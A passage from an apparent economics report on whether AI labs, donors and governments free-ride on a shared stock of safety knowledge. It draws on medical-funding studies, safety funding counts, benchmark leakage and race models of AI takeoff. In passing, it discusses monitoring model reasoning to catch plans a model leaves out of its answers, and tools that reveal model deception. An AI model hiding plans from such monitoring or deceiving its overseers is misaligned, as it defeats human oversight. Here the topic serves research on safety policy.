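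To isolate the response to US spending, Kyle and colleagues used the membership of the congressional appropriations committees, which set the budget of the National Institutes of Health. The US tends to spend more when more members come from states with research-intensive universities, and committee membership should not otherwise affect, say, French funding for malaria research.

Using only the variation in US spending that followed from committee membership, they found that a 10% increase in US spending on a disease leads other governments to spend about 2.6% less on it the following year. When they included foundations and charities, the reduction was 1.9%. They estimate that each extra dollar the US spends raises worldwide spending on the disease by 70 to 80 cents.

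That calculation assumes the US provides half of all spending. With its actual share of 59%, the estimate that includes foundations implies that others withdraw only about 13 cents per dollar.

Funders rarely started or stopped work on a disease in response to US funding. They mostly adjusted existing programmes, and did so most when the disease was common in their own country. Brazil's spending may reflect a similar response. Brazilians lost roughly 200 times as many years of healthy life to HIV/AIDS as to dengue, but their government spent about $7 million a year on dengue research and less than $1 million on HIV/AIDS, which the US was already funding heavily.

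### Reading the estimate as φ′

Kyle and colleagues measured how funders respond to a larger budget, whereas φ′ describes a response to a larger stock. If a dollar of US research adds one unit to the stock by the following year, and other funders respond to the stock, their combined reaction, (n − 1)φ′, is between about −0.13 and −0.3.

In the earlier example with three contributors, the reaction was −0.2. With the same interest and depreciation rates, which sum to 0.3, a reaction of −0.13 removes about 30% of the lifetime value of a contribution, and a reaction of −0.3 removes half. Dynamic crowding-out on this scale would be a serious problem, but there are three reasons to be cautious about these figures.

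Others' spending cuts may be temporary. If others respond to the stock of knowledge, they should keep spending less for as long as the added knowledge lasts. With a fifth of it wearing out each year and others offsetting another quarter, a little over half of the first-year cut should remain in the second year, or about 1.5% for a 10% increase in US spending. Kyle and colleagues estimate a cut of 0.6% after two years, with a margin of error that includes both 1.5% and zero.

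Static free-riding would also produce a negative estimate, as in the earlier three-lab example with outside funding. A government that learns of next year's US budget and trims its own may only be free-riding in the static sense. The estimate therefore measures static and dynamic free-riding together.

Finally, a funder who spends less on one disease may spend the money on another. Kyle and colleagues emphasise that they cannot distinguish free-riding from sensible reallocation. An officer at the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a private foundation, told them that the fund had closed its programmes in translational science, which turns laboratory findings into treatments, when the National Institutes of Health started their own. If the fund put the money into neglected subjects, the closures improved coverage.

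The study includes one measure of a stock, the number of scientific papers published on each disease so far, and its result goes in the opposite direction. Other governments spent about 7% more on a disease with 10% more papers. One would expect a positive φ′ if existing research makes new research easier. But we can't conclude that the papers caused the spending, because important or promising diseases attract both papers and money.

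### Energy research and general science budgets

Grafström, Söderholm and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge Accumulation from Public Renewable Energy R&D in the European Union*, treat research as a stock that loses value over time, as the models here do. For 12 EU countries from 1990 to 2012, they added up each government's past spending on renewable-energy research, allowing for the delay before results and for knowledge becoming outdated. They then tested whether countries with small stocks per person caught up with the leaders.

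The countries diverged instead. Grafström and colleagues say this is consistent with free-riding by some governments, but we would also expect it if the leading countries wanted to build up an export industry, or if researchers moved to where other researchers already were. Their test relates each country's stock to its own growth, not to what the other countries had built, so it does not estimate φ′.

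A more recent pattern in the same field looks more like crowding-out. In *Public Research and Development Funding for Renewable Energy Technologies in Europe*, which covers 2000 to 2020, total funding in most countries was fairly stable from 2012, but the European Commission paid a growing share of it while national budgets shrank. National governments may have cut back because the Commission was paying, or the Commission may have paid more because they were cutting back. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

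Spending can also move in the same direction. *Strategic interactions in public R&D across EU-15 countries*, by Hammadou, Paty and Savona, examined government budgets for all kinds of research and development from 1994 to 2006 in the 15 countries that made up the EU before 2004. Countries with similar economies, trade and industries tended to raise or lower their spending together. Whether they were neighbours made no difference.

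One explanation is competition, since a country may fear losing companies to a rival that spends more on research. This would make φ′ positive for reasons unrelated to the value of the knowledge. The 15 governments had also all signed up to the EU's Lisbon strategy, which set targets for research spending, and a shared target can make budgets rise together even if no government is reacting to another.

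This result may differ from that of Kyle and colleagues because the two studies looked at different types of research. Governments that fund general research hope to gain an advantage over other countries, whereas research on a tropical disease gives its funders little advantage. The studies also used different methods, so comparing them does not establish that the type of research explains the difference.

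### Carrying the estimates over to AI

None of these figures can be used as an estimate of φ′ among AI developers. Participants in the experiments saw the size of the project on a screen. A developer that can only guess how much useful safety knowledge exists would probably react less to changes in it, which weakens dynamic crowding-out but also makes it harder to reward or punish others for what they contribute.

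The laboratory games left out depreciation, which turns delay into a permanent shortfall in Fershtman and Nitzan's model. If knowledge wears out, contributors can let a stock shrink by not replacing what is lost, without taking anything from it. Their situation then falls somewhere between the two versions of the experiment, whose results differed by a factor of more than ten. Battaglini and colleagues list depreciation as something they have yet to test.

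The medical data describe the reactions of many small funders to a very large one whose budget depends on politics. They are weaker evidence about companies of similar size that watch one another closely and sell competing products. They also measure funding, not knowledge. When a field has few trained researchers, extra funding can raise their salaries before it produces more research, so when others withdraw a dollar, less knowledge may be lost than it seems.

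The method of Kyle and colleagues could still work for AI. It would require annual data on what each lab, government and foundation spends on safety research, and an event that changed one of those budgets for reasons unrelated to the state of the field, such as a foundation losing part of its endowment in a stock-market crash. If other funders then spent more on the topics the foundation had supported, and kept doing so for several years, that would be evidence of a negative φ′.

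## How well does AI safety knowledge fit the models?

The method that Kyle and colleagues used for medical research needs a yearly record of who spends what. Nobody appears to publish one for AI safety, and outsiders know least about the laboratories' own budgets. The existing counts are rough but good enough to test most of the models' assumptions, which determine whether dynamic crowding-out is large, small or absent.

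### Who contributes, and how much

Conference papers are the easiest contributions to count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by subject, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290). Nearly 60% of the safety papers in the six-year sample date from 2025. The count depends on Silva's definition of safety, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and on a rule that gives each paper a single subject. It misses preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

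Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, based on a count across about 115 organisations, compared with about 400 in 2022. Some 600 of the 1,100 do technical research, and the rest work on policy and advocacy. These figures are estimates from the organisations' websites and leave out academics who study safety without belonging to a specialist group. Press reports put the full-time safety staff of four large laboratories at about 370, or 3.4% of their employees. The two counts differ widely for OpenAI, with 25 people in one and around 200 in the other, presumably because they define safety work differently.

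The sources agree that some companies contribute almost nothing. The press count lists two or three safety staff at Elon Musk's xAI. Seven outside experts who graded nine companies' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

Philanthropic money is better documented. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, lists the main donors and explains where each figure comes from.

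| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400m | $1bn | A public post by Luke Muehlhauser, who works there |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Giving in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A guess based on $130m in grants so far |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A job advertisement |
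| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Middle of an announced range |
| Six smaller funders | about $30m | about $50m | Various, some missing |

The rows add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals are unreliable. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only its published grants, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme also pays for work on biosecurity and on young people's use of AI.

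Governments contribute too, though nobody seems to have added up their spending. A British-led fund for alignment research has £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of that. The UK AI Security Institute, which set up the fund, offers researchers up to £1 million each.

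Fershtman and Nitzan's game has several identical contributors, but contributors to AI safety differ widely. Coefficient Giving supplied over 70% of the philanthropic money in 2025, a larger share than the US government's 59% in the medical data, while most papers come from many small research groups. A university researcher gets a publication, and perhaps a job, from a safety paper however large the stock of safety knowledge already is. Such a researcher has little reason to stop because others have written more, and may even prefer a crowded field because it has the students and grants.

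Papers, staff and money all increased while the stock of safety knowledge was growing. This could be because φ′ is positive, but it could also be because AI models became far more capable over the same years. That made safety work more valuable to everyone, just as an outbreak leads every government to spend more on a disease.

Some people expect far more money to arrive. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of roughly $370 billion in gross philanthropic assets, enough for $37–100 billion a year across all causes. It then estimates how much would reach AI safety after allowing for assets that donors cannot sell quickly, slow payouts and other causes. The model is a scenario tool whose inputs are guesses, but the expectation of more money could still affect behaviour now. A donor who thinks that others will pay for a project in 2028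 brings it forward by only two years by paying for it today, and may prefer to wait. There is some reason to doubt the inflow, because the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* shows that the big funders of 2026, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, are the same ones that have supported the field for years.

### How much of the work is public?

Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title alone. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic may be an artefact because, according to a reader, many of its safety posts appear only on a separate website that the count missed.

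Even a perfect count of this kind would not measure effort because, as another reader objected, laboratories rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Free-riding depends on how much of their safety work laboratories publish, and the evidence on this is anecdotal. The same reader thought that many laboratories are still good about publishing safety work, including the commercially useful kind. Finke had heard from acquaintances at DeepMind that safety researchers there find it harder to get permission to publish.

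The Future of Life Institute graded companies on information sharing, from B+ for Anthropic down to D− for DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover practices such as publishing the instructions a company gives its model, reporting serious incidents and joining voluntary agreements, so they are only indirect evidence about whether rivals can copy its safety methods. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers became less transparent about their large models in 2025, after improving the year before.

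If a lab keeps a method secret, its rivals still benefit from the lower chance of a shared catastrophe, as in Gan's model. But they cannot use the method unless they develop it themselves, so they have less reason to cut back their own research. Secret work therefore causes less dynamic crowding-out than published work, but labs repeat the same discoveries.

Tests of AI models are an unusual case because people can use them up. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) studies benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Once the questions are public, they get into training data or developers tune their models to them, and a good score no longer means much. In the paper's model, a question's power to tell two systems apart is proportional to 1 − z, where z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked, so a question with z = 0.5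 has lost half of that power. A published benchmark is therefore more like the fish in the ocean than a stable climate, because one developer's use of it leaves less for the rest. Esposito and Zhang conclude that test-makers should publish their procedures but keep the questions still in use private.

The models also assume that everyone benefits from the stock, usually to the same degree. Silva disputes this, citing a sample of 2,182 safety papers in which only 8 mention race and none names Black communities, even though researchers have documented racial harm from AI systems for years. If the research agenda reflects the concerns of the people who set it, other groups get less from the stock, and a planner who counted everyone's benefits would change the mix of research as well as the amount.

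### Safety as something customers pay for

In the simplest models, a contributor gains from its own contribution only its share of the common benefit. But a company that stops its chatbot from insulting customers also has a better product and can charge more for it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how far this goes. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for it in reputation or fines. The provider and the agencies can each buy extra safety training, which Tsoy measures in data points. The provider's n data points help every agency but suit each one's work less well, so they are worth only n^ρ of an agency's own, with ρ between 0 and 1. An agency that wants the equivalent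 of K data points in total buys

k = max(0, K − n^ρ).

This is complete crowding-out. Whenever the provider adds the equivalent of one data point, each agency buys one fewer, until the agencies buy none.

In the basic model, the provider bears no direct cost from accidents, so it earns from safety only through the access fees it negotiates. If it captures a share s of what the agencies gain, and the agencies still buy some data themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider buys s^(1/(1 − ρ)) times the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit. For example, it buys a quarter of that amount when s and ρ are both one half. The agencies would collectively be glad to pay for more, but each negotiates its fee separately, which Tsoy describes as a collective-action problem.

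This underinvestment does not necessarily make the chatbots less safe. If the agencies are topping up the provider's work, the total stays at K, but the industry pays too much because the agencies separately buy what the provider could have bought once for everyone. Safety suffers when the provider does too little and the agencies have already stopped buying. Even then, competition encourages investment in safety, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Tsoy finds that this generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits.

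Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risk. An agency can't charge its customers for a slightly lower chance of a disaster that would hit its rivals' customers just as hard. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful, whereas Stanford HAI cites recent research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy. When the UK government announced its alignment fund, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". If he is right, safety research that the public can understand would partly pay for itself. But he was promoting the fund, and the announcement contains no evidence of how much buyers will pay.

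Suppose that, in the earlier example with three contributors, each unit a lab contributes also brings it a private return of 1 in extra sales, whatever the others do. (The calculation is the author's own.) The Markov rule changes from 12.5 − 0.1G to 13.125 − 0.1G, and the stock settles at 78.75 instead of 75. The open-loop stock also rises, from 83.3 to 85.8, so the loss from reacting to one another shrinks from 8.3 units to 7.1. Each lab contributes more, but the slope of the rule is unchanged, so it still cuts its contribution by 0.1 a year for every unit that another lab adds.

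### Does the knowledge wear out?

Esposito and Zhang describe benchmarks with nearly the same equation as the models here use for the stock:

validity next period = [1 − δ(capability, exposure)] × validity now + renewal.

The difference is that δ is not constant. It rises as the best models become more capable and as questions leak. A question separates two strong models only if it is near the limit of what they can do. Easy questions stop being informative first, and eventually only a few very hard ones still separate strong models. Esposito and Zhang give the example of SuperGLUE, a language test that replaced an easier one called GLUE. Models reached superhuman scores on SuperGLUE within eighteen months. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute noted that advanced systems were increasingly saturating the tests of their capabilities.

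Most of these tests measure what models can do, not whether they are safe. But a developer that uses a test to rule out a dangerous ability faces the same problem. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer rule out that ability, and someone has to write a harder one.

Replacements also get more expensive, because few people have the expertise to write questions near the frontier. Esposito and Zhang support this with data from micro1, a platform that hires lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals to train and evaluate AI. The premium over normal pay was about 28 percentage points larger for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. However, the data come from a single platform and show only that harder tasks pay more, while the model assumes that costs rise at an increasing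 rate.

Safety knowledge can also become obsolete without anyone leaking it. For example, developers read what a model writes while it reasons through a task, hoping to catch plans that it would leave out of its final answer. How well this works depends on how models reason, which developers only partly control. If a new model reasoned in a form that people could not follow, a single release could do damage that a formula with a fixed depreciation rate δ would spread over years. Still, a 20% yearly chance that a technique stops working affects a contributor's decision to invest in much the same way as a certain loss of 20% each year.

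Other methods have lasted well. Tsoy's 2026 list of ways to make models safer includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training, and the version from the Constitutional AI paper, in which a model does the rating. Developers were using both in 2022, several generations of models ago. The Future of Life Institute considers Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that, like Constitutional AI, rely on a written list of principles, one of the more constructive recent efforts. In these cases the method carries over to new models, but developers still have to collect new ratings and train new filters.

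Nobody appears to have measured a depreciation rate for AI safety knowledge, and Esposito and Zhang do not give δ a value. The estimates here are this report's own, based on the examples above. If a test is useful for eighteen months on average, δ is about 1/1.5, or 0.67 a year. If half of all training methods are still useful after four years, δ is about 0.17. If tests and methods each make up half the value of the stock, it would lose about 0.4 of its value in the first year and less afterwards, because the tests would become outdated first. For the whole field, a range of 0.2 to 0.4 seems reasonable, with outer limits of 0.1 and 0.7.

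The next table puts these rates into the three-contributor example, without any private return and with everything else unchanged.

| Depreciation per year | Planner's stock | Open-loop stock | Markov stock | Extra loss from reacting to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.8 | 93.8 | 87.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 93.8 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.4 | 81.8 | 60.0 | 53.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | 61.6 | 34.9 | 32.0 | 2.9 |

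Faster depreciation always makes the total shortfall worse, but the part caused by dynamic free-riding is largest at a rate a little above 0.2. If knowledge lasts for decades, the stock ends up close to full size anyway. If it is gone within eighteen months, others have little time to react to a contribution before it disappears, so the contributor hardly needs to worry about their reaction. A field that consisted mainly of tests would suffer severely from ordinary free-riding and only slightly from the dynamic kind. Rising replacement costs would also make dynamic free-riding less important relative to the ordinary kind, since the dynamic shortfall in the earlier example was large relative to the static one because contributions were cheap.

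### Does each addition matter less than the last?

Everyday safety training probably fits the models well. In Tsoy's model the cost of accidents falls with the effective amount of safety data N as 1/N^β, which is consistent with research on how models improve with more data. If β is 0.5, halving the cost of accidents takes four times as much effective data, and the first thousand examples reduce that cost much more than the next thousand. A lab whose rivals have published good methods for preventing toxic answers gains little from developing another one, and it can sensibly move its people to other work.

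The case against a good fit is that nobody has solved much of the harder problem. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company better than D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling highly advanced systems, and called current attempts "entirely inadequate". If the stock of safety knowledge is that small compared with what is needed, the next unit may be worth almost as much as the previous one, and a contributor would have little reason to slow down because a rival had made some progress. In Fershtman and Nitzan's game, this corresponds to b near zero, where dynamic free-riding disappears.

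Different kinds of knowledge can also make one another more valuable. The reviewers questioned the field's reliance on interpretability and on monitoring models' reasoning because "detection is not prevention". A tool that reveals deception is of limited use to a developer that cannot train the deception away. But with such a tool, the developer can check whether a new training method works. This makes research on training methods more worthwhile, so better detection would encourage contributions to prevention.

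More capable models also make safety knowledge more valuable, because they can do more damage and the same percentage cut in risk prevents more expected harm. This would keep contributions up even if returns diminished at any fixed level of capability, and it would make diminishing returns hard to detect in the historical record.

Returns probably diminish within an established line of work but not yet across the field. Dynamic crowding-out should therefore be strongest in established work, which is also closest to being an ordinary product feature, and weakest in research on catastrophic risk, where nearly everything remains to be done. The evidence on catastrophic risk is a panel's judgement of current practice, which does not measure what the next unit of research would achieve.

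### Can rivals see the stock?

Labs can observe far more than the open-loop model assumes. Conference proceedings are public, and anyone can repeat Silva's count. Companies publish frameworks for managing risk and reports on their new models. They also watch each other, since the Future of Life Institute found that some have made their pledges to pause development conditional on what competitors do.

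But they mostly observe activity, while a Markov strategy depends on the amount of useful knowledge, and the two can differ a great deal. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot in which one researcher checked ten alignment papers against a list of good scientific practices. None of the ten had independent verification of its results. With ten papers and one coder, the pilot can't show how common the problem is, but its result is what one would expect in a young field where publishing a new method earns more credit than checking an old one.

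Company disclosures don't fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a questionnaire because public documents left too much unanswered, and only five returned it. Stanford HAI reports that developers of the most advanced models rarely publish results from tests of responsible behaviour, and that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy or explainability over time do not exist. People even disagree about whether the stock of safety knowledge is worth anything. One reply to Finke calls everything the laboratories' safety teams do useless for preventing human extinction.

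Suppose the contributors in the three-contributor example see the stock through a measure in which half of the variation is noise. When the true stock rises by one unit, a sensible contributor will raise its own estimate by only about half a unit. The other two would then together cut back by about 0.1 a year instead of 0.2. A unit added at a stock of 75 would be worth 2.5/0.4 = 6.25 over its lifetime to the contributor who adds it, compared with 5 when the stock is perfectly visible and 8.33 when the others don't react. Noise therefore moves the outcome part of the way back to the static benchmark.

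Now suppose that the measure is precise but wrong, and everyone believes that the stock is ten units larger than it is. Each contributor following the same rule gives 1 unit a year less, and the stock settles at 69 instead of 75. Esposito and Zhang give a reason to expect overestimates. Developers gain from tests that make their own models look good, and the more a good score is worth in sales or regulatory approval, the more they gain from influencing which abilities a test covers. Leaked questions also raise scores, so published results will tend to make models look safer than they are. Contributors would then give less in response to progress that had not happened.

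Old tests also make the stock harder to observe. In Esposito and Zhang's formula, the variance of the random error in a score is inversely proportional to the square of the test's validity, so a test that has lost half its validity has four times the error variance. Like other noise, this error weakens dynamic crowding-out, but it also makes the better equilibria harder to sustain.

### The assumptions and the evidence

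The last column of the table gives the author's reading of each assumption on its own. None of the evidence measures φ′ directly.

| Assumption in the basic model | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Effect on dynamic free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Several similar contributors | One donor gave over 70% of philanthropic money in 2025; companies' safety grades run from C+ to F; many small academic groups write papers for career reasons | Unclear for donors and companies; less among academics |
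| Contributors expect others to keep giving | Philanthropic funding may triple in 2026, and some people expect much more later | More |
| Everyone can use each contribution | Conference work is public; laboratories withhold an unknown amount; published test questions lose their value | Less, to the extent that methods stay secret |
| No private return | Firms can profit from preventing everyday errors; Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk | Somewhat less for everyday errors; little change for catastrophic risk |
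| Part of the stock wears out | Some tests last about eighteen months, while some training methods from 2022 are still in use; nobody has measured δ, and 0.2 to 0.4 a year is a reasoned guess | More, because the extra loss peaks a little above 0.2 |
| Each addition is worth less than the last | Likely for established work such as reducing toxic answers; doubtful for control of highly advanced systems | More for established work; little or none for catastrophic risk |
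| Everyone can see the stock | Anyone can count papers; few people verify results, and companies disclose unevenly | Less, unless scores overstate safety and lead everyone to cut back too soon |

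## What do models of AI races say about a shared safety stock?

In the contribution games, labs choose only how much to add to the stock of safety knowledge. But labs also choose how fast to build the systems that make this knowledge necessary, and a lab that feels safer may build faster. Two models from 2026 include both speed and safety. In Gan's model, three labs race while safety knowledge scales down the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can race ahead of a rising safety threshold or keep pace with it. Labs can't choose how much to contribute to safety in either model, but both models show that rivals may change their speed when the world becomes safer.

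### A race in which knowledge lowers the danger

Gan models the labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. A capability index, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the period lasts 18 months.

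Safety knowledge G grows each month by

dG/dt = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)],

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. At a share of 5% the bracket equals 1, which gives the earlier figure of about 1.03 units a year. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half rises only with the square root of s. Five times as much safety research therefore speeds up learning by only 62%.

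The hazard rate at a lab is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−G).

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, which accrues every month. The term with k(F) is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. This second danger depends on how much capability the lab gains, not on how long that takes. Safety knowledge scales down both dangers.

Gan fitted this scenario to the AI Futures Project's judgment that the probability of catastrophe is 75% in a full-speed takeoff and 40% under a strict safety regime.

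Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability index, which a lab at full speed covers in about three months, so most of the knowledge has to exist before that half begins. If none accumulated in the first six months and the labs kept to the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 90%, by the author's own calculation from these equations. In the contribution game without depreciation, building slowly only postponed some of the benefits, but here a catastrophe may happen before they arrive.

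Gan's companion paper also supports doing safety research early. In its model, a regulator divides a single lab's computing power. The regulator moves computing power from customer services to safety research, which reduces those services by a total of about two months' average supply. If most of that research comes early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% without delaying capability.

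### Why the labs race

Each lab in the racing model wants to survive, to finish early, and to win a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever finishes first. Its payoff is

(probability of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (B + Π × chance of winning),

where T is the date it finishes, B is what the lab is worth without the prize, Π is the prize, and r is the discount rate of 0.25% a month. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

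Suppose one of three labs considers finishing a month later. The delay would make its own research less dangerous, but the lab would lose 0.25% of its payoff to discounting and about 2.5% to worse odds of winning. Each lab causes a third of the industry's hazard, so one lab's delay reduces that hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by all three would cut the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule delayed all three labs together, their odds of winning would not change, and the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the hazard by at least 0.25 points.

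| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is almost a halt. The takeoff finishes within 69 months only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Behaviour so far from anything labs have done deserves little weight. The last row, where the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, is a more useful guide to what a feasible agreement might achieve in this scenario. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

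The whole benefit of delay in this model comes from the safety stock. If nobody learned anything about safety, a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that for technology in general, stagnation is risky if a dangerous technology already exists. Faster development can then lower total risk by bringing forward technical solutions or by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may be high.

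2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a newsletter article about their work, reproduces a passage on dangerous experiments. Running the experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged, unless the danger rises more than proportionally with the speed at which people run them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that wealth lowers risk assumes that a single planner decides how much to spend on safety. Several rich contributors who free-ride on each other would spend less than that planner, so wealth would lower risk by less.

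### Rivals who speed up when safety improves

Gan then raises the safety share at every lab and lets the labs choose their speed again. The third column of the table, the author's own calculation from the model's equations, shows the risk if the labs had stayed at 50% research.

| Safety share at every lab | Research share the racing labs choose | Risk if they had stayed at 50% | Risk when they race | Risk under a common rule |
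|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

With a safety share of 25%, the labs put the rest into capability research, and the takeoff shortens from 18 months to about 16. By going faster, they lose roughly a quarter of the safety gain. The result is similar if safety research becomes more productive. Learning 25% faster would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they accelerate, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tries, racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

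Another month of delay still adds knowledge, but less danger remains for it to remove, and the prize for finishing early is as large as before, so the labs accelerate. This happens even under the common rule. With 25% faster learning, the rule raises the research share from 0.06% to 0.22%, and the risk falls only from 5.8% to 4.9%.

Some safety research could raise the total risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that choose whether to deploy a powerful technology before they know how to limit its dangers. If the states are avoiding the most powerful version because it is too risky, making it safer may lead them to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the powerful version has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so both states use a weaker one with a 5% chance. If safety research cuts the 30% to 15%, and both states find that acceptable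 and switch, the risk rises from 5% to 15%. If they had already been using the powerful version, the same research would have halved the risk.

This reversal happens only if rivals are avoiding a version of the technology because it is dangerous. It is a reason to ask what a safety result would make people willing to deploy, but it has little bearing on knowledge that protects systems already in use.

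### A safety threshold that rises by itself

Faster safety progress has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it makes restraint easier for rivals to sustain. Two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1 (unlike G, which is the size of a stock). There is no danger unless the more advanced firm is above the threshold, in which case a catastrophe that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time.

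Firm i's yearly profit is e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. The parameter α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and the smaller parameter β measures how much it loses from its rival's.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ₀ and both firms start exactly on the threshold. If they pace, which means developing at speed g together, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without any danger. With a discount rate r and a first-year profit rate of 1, each firm's total payoff is

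1 / [r − g(α − β)].

If they race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard λ₀ acts like additional discounting, and each firm gets

1 / [r + λ₀ − (α − β)].

Pacing pays at least as much as racing when

λ₀ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

This condition is not enough to rule out a race, because neither firm can choose for both. If a firm is ahead of a rival who races whatever happens, slowing to the threshold for a while lets it avoid the hazard λ₀, but it gives up progress at the rate 1 − g, which costs it α(1 − g) in profits. β drops out because the rival's speed doesn't change. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ₀ exceeds α(1 − g).

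Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from the threshold is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The next table applies the formulas to two speeds of safety progress. The numbers are the author's own, with α = 0.4, β = 0.2, r = 0.25 and a hazard of 6% a year above the threshold.

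| Speed of safety progress | Pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of | Racing stops being one above a hazard of | Payoff from pacing | Payoff from racing | Result at a hazard of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 10% a year | 20% a year | 6.7 | 9.1 | Racing |
| g = 0.9 | 2% a year | 4% a year | 14.3 | 9.1 | Pacing |

In this model, faster safety progress lets firms grow faster while staying safe, so they have less to gain by racing, even though racing itself is no less profitable.

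Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress also favours pacing when the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold at a constant or decreasing rate. So do a higher hazard and greater patience. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because the racing firms pull ahead so slowly that the hazard stays small for a long time.

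Firms can also race because safety knowledge starts too far behind, even if it grows quickly. Suppose that g = 0.9, as in the table, but both firms begin above the threshold. They could pause until safety catches up, but they would earn no growth during the pause and would remain exposed to the hazard. With these numbers, they would wait about two years at most (the author's own calculation). If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they race, even though only pacing, and not racing, would have been an equilibrium had they started on the threshold.

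The two models make different predictions about how rivals respond to better safety, partly because they describe danger differently. In Gan's model, knowledge shrinks the hazard but never removes it, so more knowledge makes each month of haste less dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that stays below the threshold faces no danger, so restraint brings a much larger benefit. Nobody has identified such a threshold for real AI systems, so a gradual decline in danger is the safer assumption. However, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can observe and respond to each other's moves, as real developers can to some extent, whereas Gan's labs each choose a research share once.

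Even the firms that pace respond to faster safety progress by speeding up. If the threshold rises at 0.6 instead of 0.5, both firms raise their speed to 0.6. They turn all the extra safety into capability, and the risk stays at zero.

### When a firm can hide its progress

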